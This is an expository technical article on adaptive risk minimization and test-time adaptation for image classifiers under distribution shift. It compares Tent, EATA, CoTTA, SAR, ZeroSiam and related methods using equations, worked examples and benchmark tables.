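An example with two writers shows how unlabelled inputs can do this. Suppose a network reduces each character to one number. Anna's a's come out at 0 and her 2s at 2, while Ben's a's come out at 2 and his 2s at 4. Both write the two characters equally often. A character at 2 could be Anna's "2" or Ben's "a", so no fixed rule can be right on more than 75% of their characters. But Anna's characters average 1 and Ben's average 3. Subtracting each writer's average puts the a's at −1 and the 2s at +1 for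 both, so the rule "negative means a" is always right.

### The objective and the training loop

An ARM model has two parts. The prediction model $g(x;\theta)$ is an ordinary classifier with weights $\theta$. The adaptation procedure $h$ takes those weights and $K$ unlabelled inputs from one domain, and returns adjusted weights $\theta'$. It may have weights of its own, written $\psi$ here. The objective is

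$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_k,y_k)\sim p(\cdot\mid z)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),\,y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\ldots,x_K;\psi)$$

where $z$ is a training domain and every training domain has the same chance of selection. ERM minimizes the loss of $\theta$, but ARM minimizes the loss of $\theta'$, the weights after adaptation. Nothing in the objective rewards good predictions before adaptation.

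Each training step imitates what will happen in use:

1. Pick a training domain at random, such as one writer.
2. Draw $K$ labelled examples from it.
3. Compute $\theta'$ from the inputs alone, without the labels.
4. Predict the labels of the same $K$ examples with $\theta'$, and compute the loss from the true labels.
5. Follow the gradient of that loss back through the adaptation, and update both $\theta$ and $\psi$.

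After training, the model adapts to each batch as in step 3 and then predicts. ARM is a form of meta-learning, in which training improves a model's ability to learn from new data. Most meta-learning methods adapt to a few labelled examples and must measure the loss on different ones, because the model could otherwise memorize the labels. ARM can adapt to a set of examples and measure the loss on the same ones, because adaptation never uses labels.

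### Three ways to adapt

Zhang and colleagues built three versions, each from an existing method.

ARM-CML ("contextual meta-learning") adds a context network, which turns each input in the batch into a vector. The average of these vectors, $c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k c_k$, describes the domain. The prediction network receives this average along with each input. In the experiments, $c$ had the dimensions of an image, so it could be stacked on each picture like an extra colour channel.

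ARM-BN adapts through batch normalization and draws each training batch from a single domain, so the network is trained to use the statistics of one domain at a time. Subtracting Anna's or Ben's average is a simple example of the same method. ARM-BN has no extra weights $\psi$, and Zhang and colleagues note that implementing it takes one changed line of code in a standard library.

ARM-LL adapts by gradient descent on a learned loss. A small network turns the model's output for each input into a number, and the model takes one step that shrinks the length of the resulting vector $v$:

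$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \lVert v\rVert_2$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. Tent always lowers entropy, whereas ARM-LL learns a loss for which such a step improves the predictions, at least on the training domains.

The first two versions can also handle inputs that arrive one at a time. After $t$ inputs, ARM-CML updates its running context $c$ to $\frac{t}{t+1}c + \frac{1}{t+1}c_{\text{new}}$, so it doesn't need to store the old inputs. In the February 2021 preprint, ARM-CML and ARM-BN came close to their full accuracy after 10 rotated digits or 25 corrupted photographs, although they were trained on batches of 50.

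### What the inputs have to reveal

ARM assumes that the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$, carries information about the rule that links inputs to labels, $p(y \mid x)$. If the two vary independently from domain to domain, an unlabelled batch does not help the model infer the rule, however large the batch is. Suppose a third writer, Carla, makes 2s that come out at 0 and a's that come out at 2. Her characters have the same distribution as Anna's but with the labels reversed, so no method can tell the two writers apart without a label.

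In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues make the favourable case precise with a lemma by Blanchard and colleagues. Suppose $p(x)$ fully determines $p(y \mid x)$, and the test domains come from the same distribution over domains as the training domains. Then the best adaptive model is as accurate in almost every domain as the best model trained for that domain alone. This result assumes an ideal model that receives $p(x)$ itself instead of a batch of 50 inputs, and that has minimized the expected loss over all possible domains instead of a few dozen.

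Zhang and colleagues restate the condition as whether an expert who knew only the distribution of the inputs could label them correctly. They judge that an expert could do this for their own test sets and for the standard benchmarks. An expert could certainly do it for most photographs, but could usually label each one without knowing the distribution, so the batch would add little. ARM can help most when single inputs are ambiguous and the batch removes the ambiguity.

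*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) tests for this directly by checking whether a set of inputs identifies the domain better than a single input does. In its toy dataset, the domains are overlapping clouds of points, so one point rarely shows which domain it came from. The closer together the domains' averages are, the more points a model needs to distinguish them. A model given the domain's name did slightly better than one that had to infer the domain from a set of inputs. This is expected, because the set can't contain more information about the label than the domain itself.

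The batch can also be unhelpful. If Anna's batch contains only 2s and Ben's contains only a's, every character in both batches is at 2. The batches are therefore identical, and subtracting the average moves every character to 0.

### The four original experiments

Zhang and colleagues chose problems on which they expected adaptation to help:

- Rotated MNIST has digits turned by 0 to 130 degrees in steps of 10, and each angle is a domain. Training includes 7,560 images at each of the three smallest angles but only 108 at each of the two largest. The test uses the same angles.
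- FEMNIST has digits and upper- and lower-case letters, 62 classes in all, sorted by writer. Training uses 262 writers and the test uses 35 others.
- CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C contain small photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Training covers 56 combinations of corruption and severity, and the test covers 22 others, mostly of new types.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times and chose the training checkpoint by its worst-domain accuracy on validation data. In the last three datasets, the validation data came from separate writers and corruptions. The table gives average accuracy over the test domains, then accuracy in the worst one. Test-time training, which continues to train the network during use by having it predict how an image has been rotated, was among the strongest competing methods.

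| Method (February 2021) | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.6 / 74.3 | 80.1 / 62.9 | 69.8 / 49.6 | 41.4 / 19.3 |
| Batch-normalization adaptation | 93.9 / 75.1 | 81.1 / 66.9 | 79.4 / 62.5 | 42.8 / 23.9 |
| Test-time training | 95.4 / 81.1 | 83.4 / 64.1 | 75.6 / 66.6 | 41.4 / 19.7 |
| ARM-CML | 96.7 / 88.7 | 85.7 / 67.8 | 79.2 / 67.7 | 43.3 / 21.4 |
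| ARM-BN | 95.3 / 82.8 | 85.7 / 72.6 | 80.9 / 71.1 | 44.9 / 27.7 |
| ARM-LL | 96.3 / 87.2 | 85.6 / 69.6 | 75.7 / 66.9 | 44.2 / 27.1 |

ARM-BN beats ERM in every column, but the source of the gain varies. On FEMNIST, normalizing with the test batch raises ERM's average by only 1.0 point, and also training on single-writer batches adds another 4.6. On CIFAR-10-C, normalizing with the test batch adds 9.6 points to the average and training on single-domain batches adds only 1.5, although that training adds 8.6 points in the worst domain. This difference between the datasets fits the idea behind ARM, since the same shape can stand for different characters depending on the writer, while fog or noise mostly changes an image's statistics.

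Another comparison isolates the effect of the special training more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained the context network on batches that mixed all the writers, so its output could not describe any one writer. Average accuracy on FEMNIST fell from 85.7% to 81.5%, and worst-domain accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 88.7% to 78.2%.

Some versions of ARM are sometimes less accurate than simpler methods. On CIFAR-10-C, ARM-LL's average accuracy is 3.7 points lower than that of batch-normalization adaptation, and ARM-CML's is 0.2 points lower. In the worst domain of Tiny ImageNet-C, ARM-CML is 2.5 points less accurate than batch-normalization adaptation. On the rotated digits, ARM-BN's average accuracy is slightly lower than that of test-time training and that of an invariance method that matches feature distributions across domains (95.6%).

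ARM also needs domain labels and many domains in training. Meta-learning treats each domain roughly as ordinary training treats an example, so it risks overfitting when there are only a handful. These four datasets have between 14 and 262 training domains. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the domain labels on the rotated digits and had another network sort the images into 12 groups, ARM-CML's worst-domain accuracy dropped to 81.7%, still 7.4 points above ERM's. The choice of domains can also make ARM look better than it is. When every domain in a benchmark contains a single class, as in some earlier work on robustness, an adaptive model can raise its accuracy just by learning to give the whole batch the same label.

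### What changed in the published version

The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2021 with the same four test sets but new numbers. Zhang and colleagues explain that they had reorganized the code, tuned all the methods further and standardized results across their computers.

| Method (NeurIPS 2021) | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.6 / 74.5 | 79.1 / 62.4 | 70.4 / 54.1 | 41.9 / 20.3 |
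| Batch-normalization adaptation | 94.4 / 78.0 | 80.0 / 65.7 | 70.9 / 60.6 | 42.8 / 26.5 |
| Test-time training | 95.4 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 68.6 | 71.7 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 27.6 |
| ARM-CML | 96.3 / 88.0 | 86.4 / 70.9 | 70.3 / 61.2 | 43.3 / 29.1 |
| ARM-BN | 95.6 / 83.3 | 83.2 / 64.5 | 72.4 / 61.7 | 43.3 / 28.3 |
| ARM-LL | 96.9 / 88.9 | 84.3 / 67.0 | 72.5 / 61.2 | 35.7 / 25.4 |

ARM's gains shrank the most on CIFAR-10-C, where ARM-BN's average lead over ERM fell from 11.1 points to 2.0 and its worst-domain lead over batch-normalization adaptation fell from 8.6 points to 1.1. On FEMNIST, ARM-BN's worst-domain accuracy is now below that of batch-normalization adaptation, though the difference is well within the noise. On Tiny ImageNet-C, ARM-LL's average accuracy is 6.2 points below ERM's. The best ARM version still has the highest accuracy in every column, but a user would have to know in advance which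 version to choose. The handwriting and rotation results held up much better and are the best evidence for ARM.

Zhang and colleagues made a slightly more modest claim in the published abstract than in the preprint's, replacing "consistent gains of 1-4% test accuracy" with gains of that size "on a number of" problems. They also added five datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, on which ARM-BN's results ranged from a large gain over ERM in tumour detection to a large loss on satellite images.

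### Using colour instead of ignoring it

Colored MNIST was designed to reward a model for ignoring colour. The version in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, has three domains. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in the first, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, while shape agrees with it in 75% everywhere. No fixed rule can average more than 75% accuracy across the three domains. A model that knew the domain could average 86.7% by following colour in the first two and reversing it in the third.

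An unlabelled batch is enough to identify the domain. In the first domain, colour agrees with shape in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of images. The corresponding figures are 65% for the second domain and 30% for the third. A model that can recognize digits therefore only needs to check how often each colour appears with the low digits.

In the ICLR 2021 version of the comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ARM-CML on two of these domains and tested it on the third, for each choice of test domain:

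| Test domain | ERM | ARM | Best rule using shape alone | Best rule if the domain is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees in 90% | 71.7% | 82.0% | 75% | 90% |
| Colour agrees in 80% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 75% | 80% |
| Colour agrees in 10% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 75% | 90% |
| Average | 51.5% | 56.2% | 75% | 86.7% |

ARM had the highest average of the 14 algorithms, and none of the other 13 averaged above 52.1%. In the first two rows it beat the best possible rule based on shape, so it must have used colour. For each of those rows, colour predicted the label in the same direction as in the test domain in one training domain and in the opposite direction in the other, so ARM could learn to tell them apart. In the last row, colour predicted the label in the same direction in both training domains, so ARM could not learn that this relationship might reverse. It did as badly as ERM on the shift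 for which Arjovsky and colleagues devised the test.

The lead also depends on how the experimenter picks the hyperparameters. These scores come from selection on held-out data from the training domains. If selection instead leaves out one training domain at a time, ARM scores 36.8% and ERM 36.7%. With oracle selection, ARM reaches 63.2%, but IRM reaches 67.7% because it scores 58.5% in the reversed domain. Across all seven DomainBed datasets, ARM's average was half a point below ERM's.

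### From a summary of the batch to the batch itself

ARM-CML compresses everything it knows about a domain into one average. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, object that averaging dilutes the few examples that matter most for a given input, such as the one other loop on a writer's page. They borrow a solution from language models, which adjust their output to the text that precedes it. Their method, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), feeds a transformer a sequence of images from one domain and trains it to predict each label from the image and all the unlabelled images before it:

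$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{t}\ell\big(h(x_j;\,x_1,\ldots,x_{j-1}),\,y_j\big)\right]$$

The transformer can give each earlier image a different weight for each new one. The first image in every sequence has no context, so ICRM, unlike ARM, also learns to predict without context. Gupta and colleagues prove that the ideal ICRM model behaves like ERM when there is no context. As the context from a training domain grows, the model approaches the best predictor for that domain, provided the context reveals what distinguishes the domain.

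Their theorem for new domains covers two classes whose features follow bell curves. Unlabelled data can reveal the two clusters but not which class each one represents. The theorem guarantees the best possible predictions if the new domain's clusters are more like those of some training domain than like any training domain's clusters with the labels swapped, a condition that writers like Carla don't meet.

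Gupta and colleagues also see ICRM as a form of invariance, but one that comes from adding a feature, whereas IRM looks for invariance by removing features. Suppose the label is $y = \alpha x_1 + \beta\mu_2 + \varepsilon$, where $\mu_2$ is the average of a second input $x_2$ in the current domain. A regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ generally gets $\alpha$ wrong if the two inputs are correlated. Adding the domain's averages as inputs lets the regression find $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are the same in every domain.

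The experiments compared the methods with no context and with 100 unlabelled images as context. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from several hospitals. The table gives average test accuracy without context, then with it.

| Method | FEMNIST | Rotated MNIST | Camelyon17 | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no context) | 79.3 | 94.2 | 68.6 | 31.8 |
| ARM | 49.5 → 84.6 | 36.5 → 95.5 | 61.2 → 59.7 | 30.8 → 31.0 |
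| ICRM | 78.7 → 87.8 | 93.6 → 96.2 | 92.0 → 90.8 | 38.3 → 39.2 |

ARM again improves average accuracy on handwriting here, but for the worst writer it scores 58.8%, no better than ERM's 59.0%, while ICRM reaches 70.6%. Without context, ARM is nearly unusable on the first two datasets, which is unsurprising because it was never trained without a batch. On Camelyon17, its accuracy is 8.9 points below ERM's even with 100 images. However, Gupta and colleagues used the context-network version of ARM, and ARM-BN did far better on the same data in the NeurIPS paper.

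ICRM's gains have two different sources. On FEMNIST the gain comes from adaptation, since accuracy rises by 9 points once context is available and drops from 87.8% to 80.9% if the training sequences mix writers. On Camelyon17, ICRM scores 92.0% without any context, and mixing the hospitals in training makes no difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. The same transformer trained without context scored 50.1%, which is evidence that the larger network alone doesn't explain the gain. But 50.1% is about chance on a two-way task, so this baseline may have trained badly.

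Microscopy has become a natural use for ARM-BN. In drug screening, robots photograph cells on plates, and images from different plates differ for technical reasons unrelated to the drugs. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) describes a state-of-the-art correction that draws each batch from a single plate and computes the normalization statistics from that batch, which is in effect ARM-BN.

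*Stabilizing In-Context Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Biomedical Images Through Controls*, presented at ICML 2026, found that such methods lose accuracy when batches are small or the mix of classes changes, both of which are common in practice. Its remedy, CS-ARM-BN, adapts the model during both training and use with the untreated control cells that every experiment already includes. A plate full of one drug can shift a batch's average, but untreated cells are the same kind of sample on every plate, so a change in their statistics is much more likely to come from the plate itself.

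## The case for adapting a finished model on unlabelled data

ARM prepares a model for adaptation in advance, using training data sorted by domain. Most models in use never had this preparation, and the people who run them often have neither the training data nor the money to train again. TTA needs only the finished source model and the inputs it receives anyway. Wang and colleagues, who introduced Tent, write: "If the model can be run, it can be adapted." (Strictly, the model must also output probabilities and allow the computation of gradients.)

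Adapting in use also removes the need to foresee the shift. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) points out that training on one kind of distortion, such as Gaussian noise, often doesn't improve robustness to another. The inputs carry information about the shift, and inputs with the same shift tend to arrive together. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) mentions a factory camera that collects dirt and a car that drives through a sandstorm. Both produce a long run of pictures with the same distortion. Large services also process inputs in batches of hundreds or thousands to save computing costs. As *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) notes, they therefore hold an unlabelled sample of the new distribution for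 a few milliseconds before each prediction.

### A second task that needs no labels

The earliest of the main methods, test-time training, still had to change how the model was trained. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, built a network with shared lower layers and two outputs. One output names the object. The other guesses whether the program has turned the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which needs no human labels because the program did the turning. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

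$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_e,\theta_m)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_e,\theta_s)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_e$ are the shared weights, and $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$ belong to the object task and the rotation task.

At test time, the pictures have no object labels, but the model can still train on the rotation task. For each new picture, the standard version takes ten gradient steps on $\ell_s$, using randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the picture. It then predicts the object label with the adjusted shared weights and discards the adjustment. The online version takes one step per picture and keeps the adjustment for the next one.

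This helps only if the gradients of both tasks move the shared weights in similar directions. Sun and colleagues show that, for a simple convex model, correlated gradients are roughly sufficient. Their results on video frames are consistent with this. Compared with the same two-task network without adaptation, online adaptation raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 22.4% but left it at 70.2% on airplanes, for which predicting rotation is a less meaningful task.

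On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the online version often lowered the error by more than 10 points compared with the unadapted two-task network, and by 38 points on pixelated images. It never raised the error by more than 0.2 points. It also beat a domain adaptation method on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although that method used the whole unlabelled test set during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that domain adaptation must find features that work on both the old and the new distribution, while their model does not have to keep working on the old one.

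### Recomputing the averages

Batch-normalization adaptation needs no second task, no gradients and no change to training. To see how much it can do, suppose a network reduces each picture to one feature, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for class A and −1 for class B. The network predicts class A when the feature is above 0. If the classes are equally common, it is right 84.1% of the time.

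Now a new camera adds 2 to every value. Class A is centred at 3, and the network gets 99.9% of its pictures right. Class B is centred at 1, and the network gets only 15.9% of its pictures right, because the rest fall above the threshold. Overall accuracy drops to 57.9%. A large balanced batch from the new camera has an average of 2. Subtracting that average moves the classes back to +1 and −1 and restores the original 84.1% accuracy without labels. The batch must be balanced because an excess of one class would also move the average.

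Averages from a few pictures are noisy, so Schneider and colleagues blend the stored statistics with those of the $n$ test pictures:

$$\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+N}$$

The subscripts $s$ and $t$ stand for source and test, $w$ is the weight of the test pictures, and $N$ acts as a made-up count of training pictures. With $N = 16$ and eight test pictures, the threshold in the example moves a third of the way, to about 0.67, and accuracy rises to about 68%. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 test pictures.

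They tested the method on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. The usual score, where lower is better, divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. Adaptation lowered this score from 76.7% to 62.2% for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and raised its plain accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adapting on only eight pictures lowered the score to 65.0%, and adapting on one lowered it to 71.4%. All 25 models taken from a standard library improved, typically by about ten points. Adaptation also lowered the score of a ResNet-50 trained with the best data augmentation of the time, from 53.6% to 45.4%, so it provides a gain beyond that from augmentation.

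Nado and colleagues published the same idea in the same month and reached 60.28%. They described the method as a "one line code change". They also found that the model's confidence matched its accuracy better after adaptation. Their results were weaker on more natural shifts and mixed for pretrained models. Schneider and colleagues found no gain for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion images.

The statistics can also be used to predict accuracy without labels. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between the stored statistics and those of the test pictures, and fitted a line relating that distance to accuracy. The predictions were off by one or two points when they had fitted the line on the same corruption, but by 5 to 15 points when they had fitted it on a different corruption of the same broad category.

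### Tent

Tent adds learning to batch-normalization adaptation. Its loss is the average entropy of the predictions for a batch of $B$ inputs,

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ for input $i$. Tent changes only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ in the normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. For each batch, it

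1. computes new normalization means and variances from the batch, layer by layer;
2. predicts the labels;
3. computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$;
4. takes one step that lowers $L$, and uses the new values for the next batch.

Tent updates only a small number of parameters as a safety measure. The source model's weights are the only record of the training data, and when Wang and colleagues used Tent to update all of them, the adapted model never beat the unadapted one.

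A two-class example shows what an entropy step does. Let the network output a number $z$, called a logit, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the probability of class A. The entropy changes with $p$ at the rate $\log\frac{1-p}{p} = -z$, and $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives the slope

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

At $z = 2$ the model gives class A a probability of 0.88 and the slope is −0.21, so a gradient descent step raises $z$. At $z = -2$ the slope is +0.21, so the step makes $z$ more negative. In both cases the step makes the model more confident in its current prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

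Entropy minimization can correct errors because all the pictures share the parameters it adjusts. Suppose the logits used to be +4 for class A and −4 for class B, and a new camera adds 3 to both, giving 7 and −1. Both guesses are still right, but the second is less certain. Suppose also that the method can adjust one offset added to every logit. The A pictures have almost no influence on it, because the slope of the entropy at 7 is only −0.006. The slope at −1 is +0.20, so the B pictures lower the offset, which undoes the camera's effect. If the camera had added 5, the B pictures would be at +1, misclassified as A, and would raise the offset instead. Entropy minimization therefore works here as long as the uncertain guesses are mostly right. The normalization in step 1 helps because it removes much of the camera's effect before any learning starts.

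In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues compared error rates on the most severe corruptions of two sets of small photographs:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Test-time training | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Batch-normalization adaptation | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the normalization, but the entropy steps add three to five points. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for batch-normalization adaptation. The best robust training methods of the time had an error of 50.2%, or 47.4% with outside images.

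Tent also worked on some shifts that were not corruptions. A model trained on house numbers misclassified 18.2% of handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent reduced this to 10.0%, a lower error than that of two domain adaptation methods that also used the original training data. Tent failed on the reverse shift, from handwriting to house numbers. When Wang and colleagues adapted on an equal number of other pictures from the same domain instead of the test pictures, the test error changed by less than 0.1 points. Tent had therefore adapted to the domain rather than to individual pictures.

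### Resetting or carrying the changes forward

Tent's adaptation loop doesn't specify when to reset the model to its original weights. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "episodic" adaptation, which resets the model after each batch, from "online" adaptation, which lets the changes accumulate. A third option is to reset whenever the domain changes.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran Tent in all three ways, along with their own method, EATA. The table shows the average error rates for ResNet-50 over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

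| Method | Reset | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | – | 82.0% |
| Batch-normalization adaptation | Every batch | 66.5% |
| Tent | Every batch | 69.4% |
| Tent | Every new corruption | 57.4% |
| EATA | Every new corruption | 52.2% |
| EATA | Never | 52.0% |

Resetting Tent after every batch is safe, but it discards the updates from its entropy steps and performs slightly worse than batch-normalization adaptation alone. Keeping the updates throughout one corruption lowers the error by 12 points. But when Niu and colleagues never reset Tent, its accuracy fell rapidly after the first three corruptions and eventually reached 0%. Resetting at each new domain avoids this but requires knowing when the domain has changed, and that information is rarely available outside a benchmark.

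EATA has two filters to make accumulation safer. The first excludes pictures whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum (2.76 out of 6.91 for 1,000 classes), because the model's guesses on them are often wrong and an entropy step would strengthen those guesses. The second skips pictures whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the first filter lowered Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and adding the second lowered it to 65.0%. The second filter mainly reduced the number of pictures used for learning, from 26,694 to 19,121. Seto and colleagues compare the first filter to a curriculum that starts with the easy examples, but object that some pictures never contribute and that adaptation starts slowly.

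EATA's other safeguard is against forgetting. Tent can lose accuracy on ordinary, undistorted pictures after it has adapted to distorted ones. Sun and colleagues saw forgetting as an advantage, but it is a problem for a camera that will see clear weather again. EATA adds a penalty,

$$\beta\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{o}$ is a parameter's original value, $\omega_i$ measures how much the parameter matters for undistorted pictures, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With it, EATA kept nearly all of its accuracy on undistorted pictures even when it was never reset. The penalty costs almost nothing on distorted pictures, but estimating $\omega_i$ takes a few hundred to 2,000 unlabelled pictures from the original distribution. *RDumb* (2023) complains that EATA's published code takes them from the clean ImageNet validation set, which the method is not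 supposed to have.

CoTTA, introduced by Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, keeps two copies of the network. The "student" learns from each batch. The "teacher" makes the final predictions and provides the targets for the student, and its weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

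With $\alpha$ close to 1, one bad batch changes the teacher only slightly. When the source model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of that image. After every step, CoTTA also resets each of the student's weights to its original value with a probability of 1%. A weight therefore accumulates changes for 100 steps on average before it is reset, which prevents the student from drifting away from the source model indefinitely.

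The next table shows error rates when the corruptions follow one another without a reset. In the first two columns the corruptions change abruptly at the highest severity. In the last column the severity rises and falls gradually.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10-C, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Batch-normalization adaptation | 20.4% | 35.4% | 13.7% |
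| Tent | 20.7% | 60.9% | 30.7% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 32.5% | 10.4% |

On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA's teacher alone brought the error down to 18.3%, adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding the restored weights lowered it to 16.2%. Tent had an error of 18.6% when it was reset at every new corruption, so CoTTA did better without any signal that the corruption had changed.

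An independent comparison, *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023), found that most methods were less effective when they carried changes to the model from one domain to the next. CoTTA was an exception on the two CIFAR datasets, and EATA had the highest average accuracy in both settings. However, a stream of fifteen corruptions is short. When *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, CoTTA eventually did worse than the paper's own method, even when its teacher was updated very slowly ($\alpha = 0.9999$).

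*RDumb* proposes a cruder safeguard, resetting to the source model at regular intervals. This discards useful changes along with harmful ones, but it limits how long any mistake can last and doesn't require detecting a change of domain. That is a considerable advantage for a system that has to run unattended for months.

### Preventing collapse

The easiest way to minimize entropy is to give every picture the same label with complete confidence, a state called collapse. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied collapse under three conditions common in practice: mixed corruptions, very small batches, and pictures that arrive sorted by class. All three distort the batch statistics, so their method, SAR, works best with networks that normalize each picture separately. These networks were more stable but could still collapse under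 Tent. The gradients became very large shortly before a collapse and shrank almost to zero afterwards.

SAR uses EATA's entropy threshold to remove many of the pictures that produce large gradients. For the rest, it minimizes the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} H(x;\theta+\epsilon)$$

SAR moves the weights a small step in a direction that raises the entropy, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss, where a large mistaken update does less damage. SAR also tracks the running average of the entropy and restores the source model when the average falls too low, because a collapsed model makes extremely confident predictions.

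SAR raised a vision transformer's accuracy on the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C from 29.9% to 58.0% when the pictures were sorted by class, compared with 47.3% for Tent. In a separate test of SAR's parts, the filter raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, the flatness term then raised it to 54.5%, and the recovery rule finally raised it to 58.2%. The last gain came entirely from snow and frost, the two corruptions on which the filter and the flatness term had failed.

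SAR², a 2025 extension, is designed to stop collapse earlier. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found two warning signs in the network's features. The features become more correlated with one another, and the average of the features from all classes starts to look like one particular class. A healthy classifier should give an uncertain prediction for that average, so SAR² penalizes the gap between the maximum possible entropy and the prediction's entropy. With two classes, the gap is 0 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.37 for a 90–10 one. SAR² also penalizes the correlations, and it stores a running average for each class so that both penalties work with batches of one picture. Niu and colleagues report an accuracy 21.9 points above SAR's for a ResNet-50 on a continuous stream with imbalanced classes. In all their experiments, SAR needed the recovery rule three times and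 SAR² never needed it.

ZeroSiam, by Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), changes the structure of the loss. It inserts a small linear layer between the features and the classifier, and computes two predictions for each picture: $p^o$ with the extra layer and $p^r$ without it. The loss is

$$L = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions, and the gradient treats $p^r$ as a constant. The extra layer starts out changing nothing, so the predictions are equal at first. Shortcuts such as favouring one class for every picture are simple enough for this layer to learn. But as it learns them, $p^o$ moves away from $p^r$ and the penalty grows. Even a fixed random layer raised accuracy from Tent's 47.3% to 60.7% in one test, and the trainable layer reached 64.1%, so most of the benefit comes from the asymmetry between the two predictions.

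Chen and colleagues tested ZeroSiam on five networks, again at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. The table gives average accuracy.

| Condition | Source model | Tent | EATA | SAR | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption, shuffled pictures | 29.0% | 33.5% | 47.5% | 38.0% | 50.1% |
| One corruption, sorted by class | 29.0% | 30.9% | 40.7% | 38.8% | 52.9% |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 29.9% | 14.3% | 42.9% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
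| Adapting only on pictures the source model gets wrong | 29.0% | 21.7% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 52.0% |

With batches of one picture, ZeroSiam scored 52.5% and the next best method 44.0%. It takes no longer to run than Tent. These are large gains, but overlapping teams developed EATA, SAR and ZeroSiam and also devised the harder tests. The SAR paper introduced the sorted, mixed and single-picture tests, and Chen and colleagues added the one on misclassified pictures. On mixed corruptions, EATA was two points more accurate than ZeroSiam with one of the five networks.

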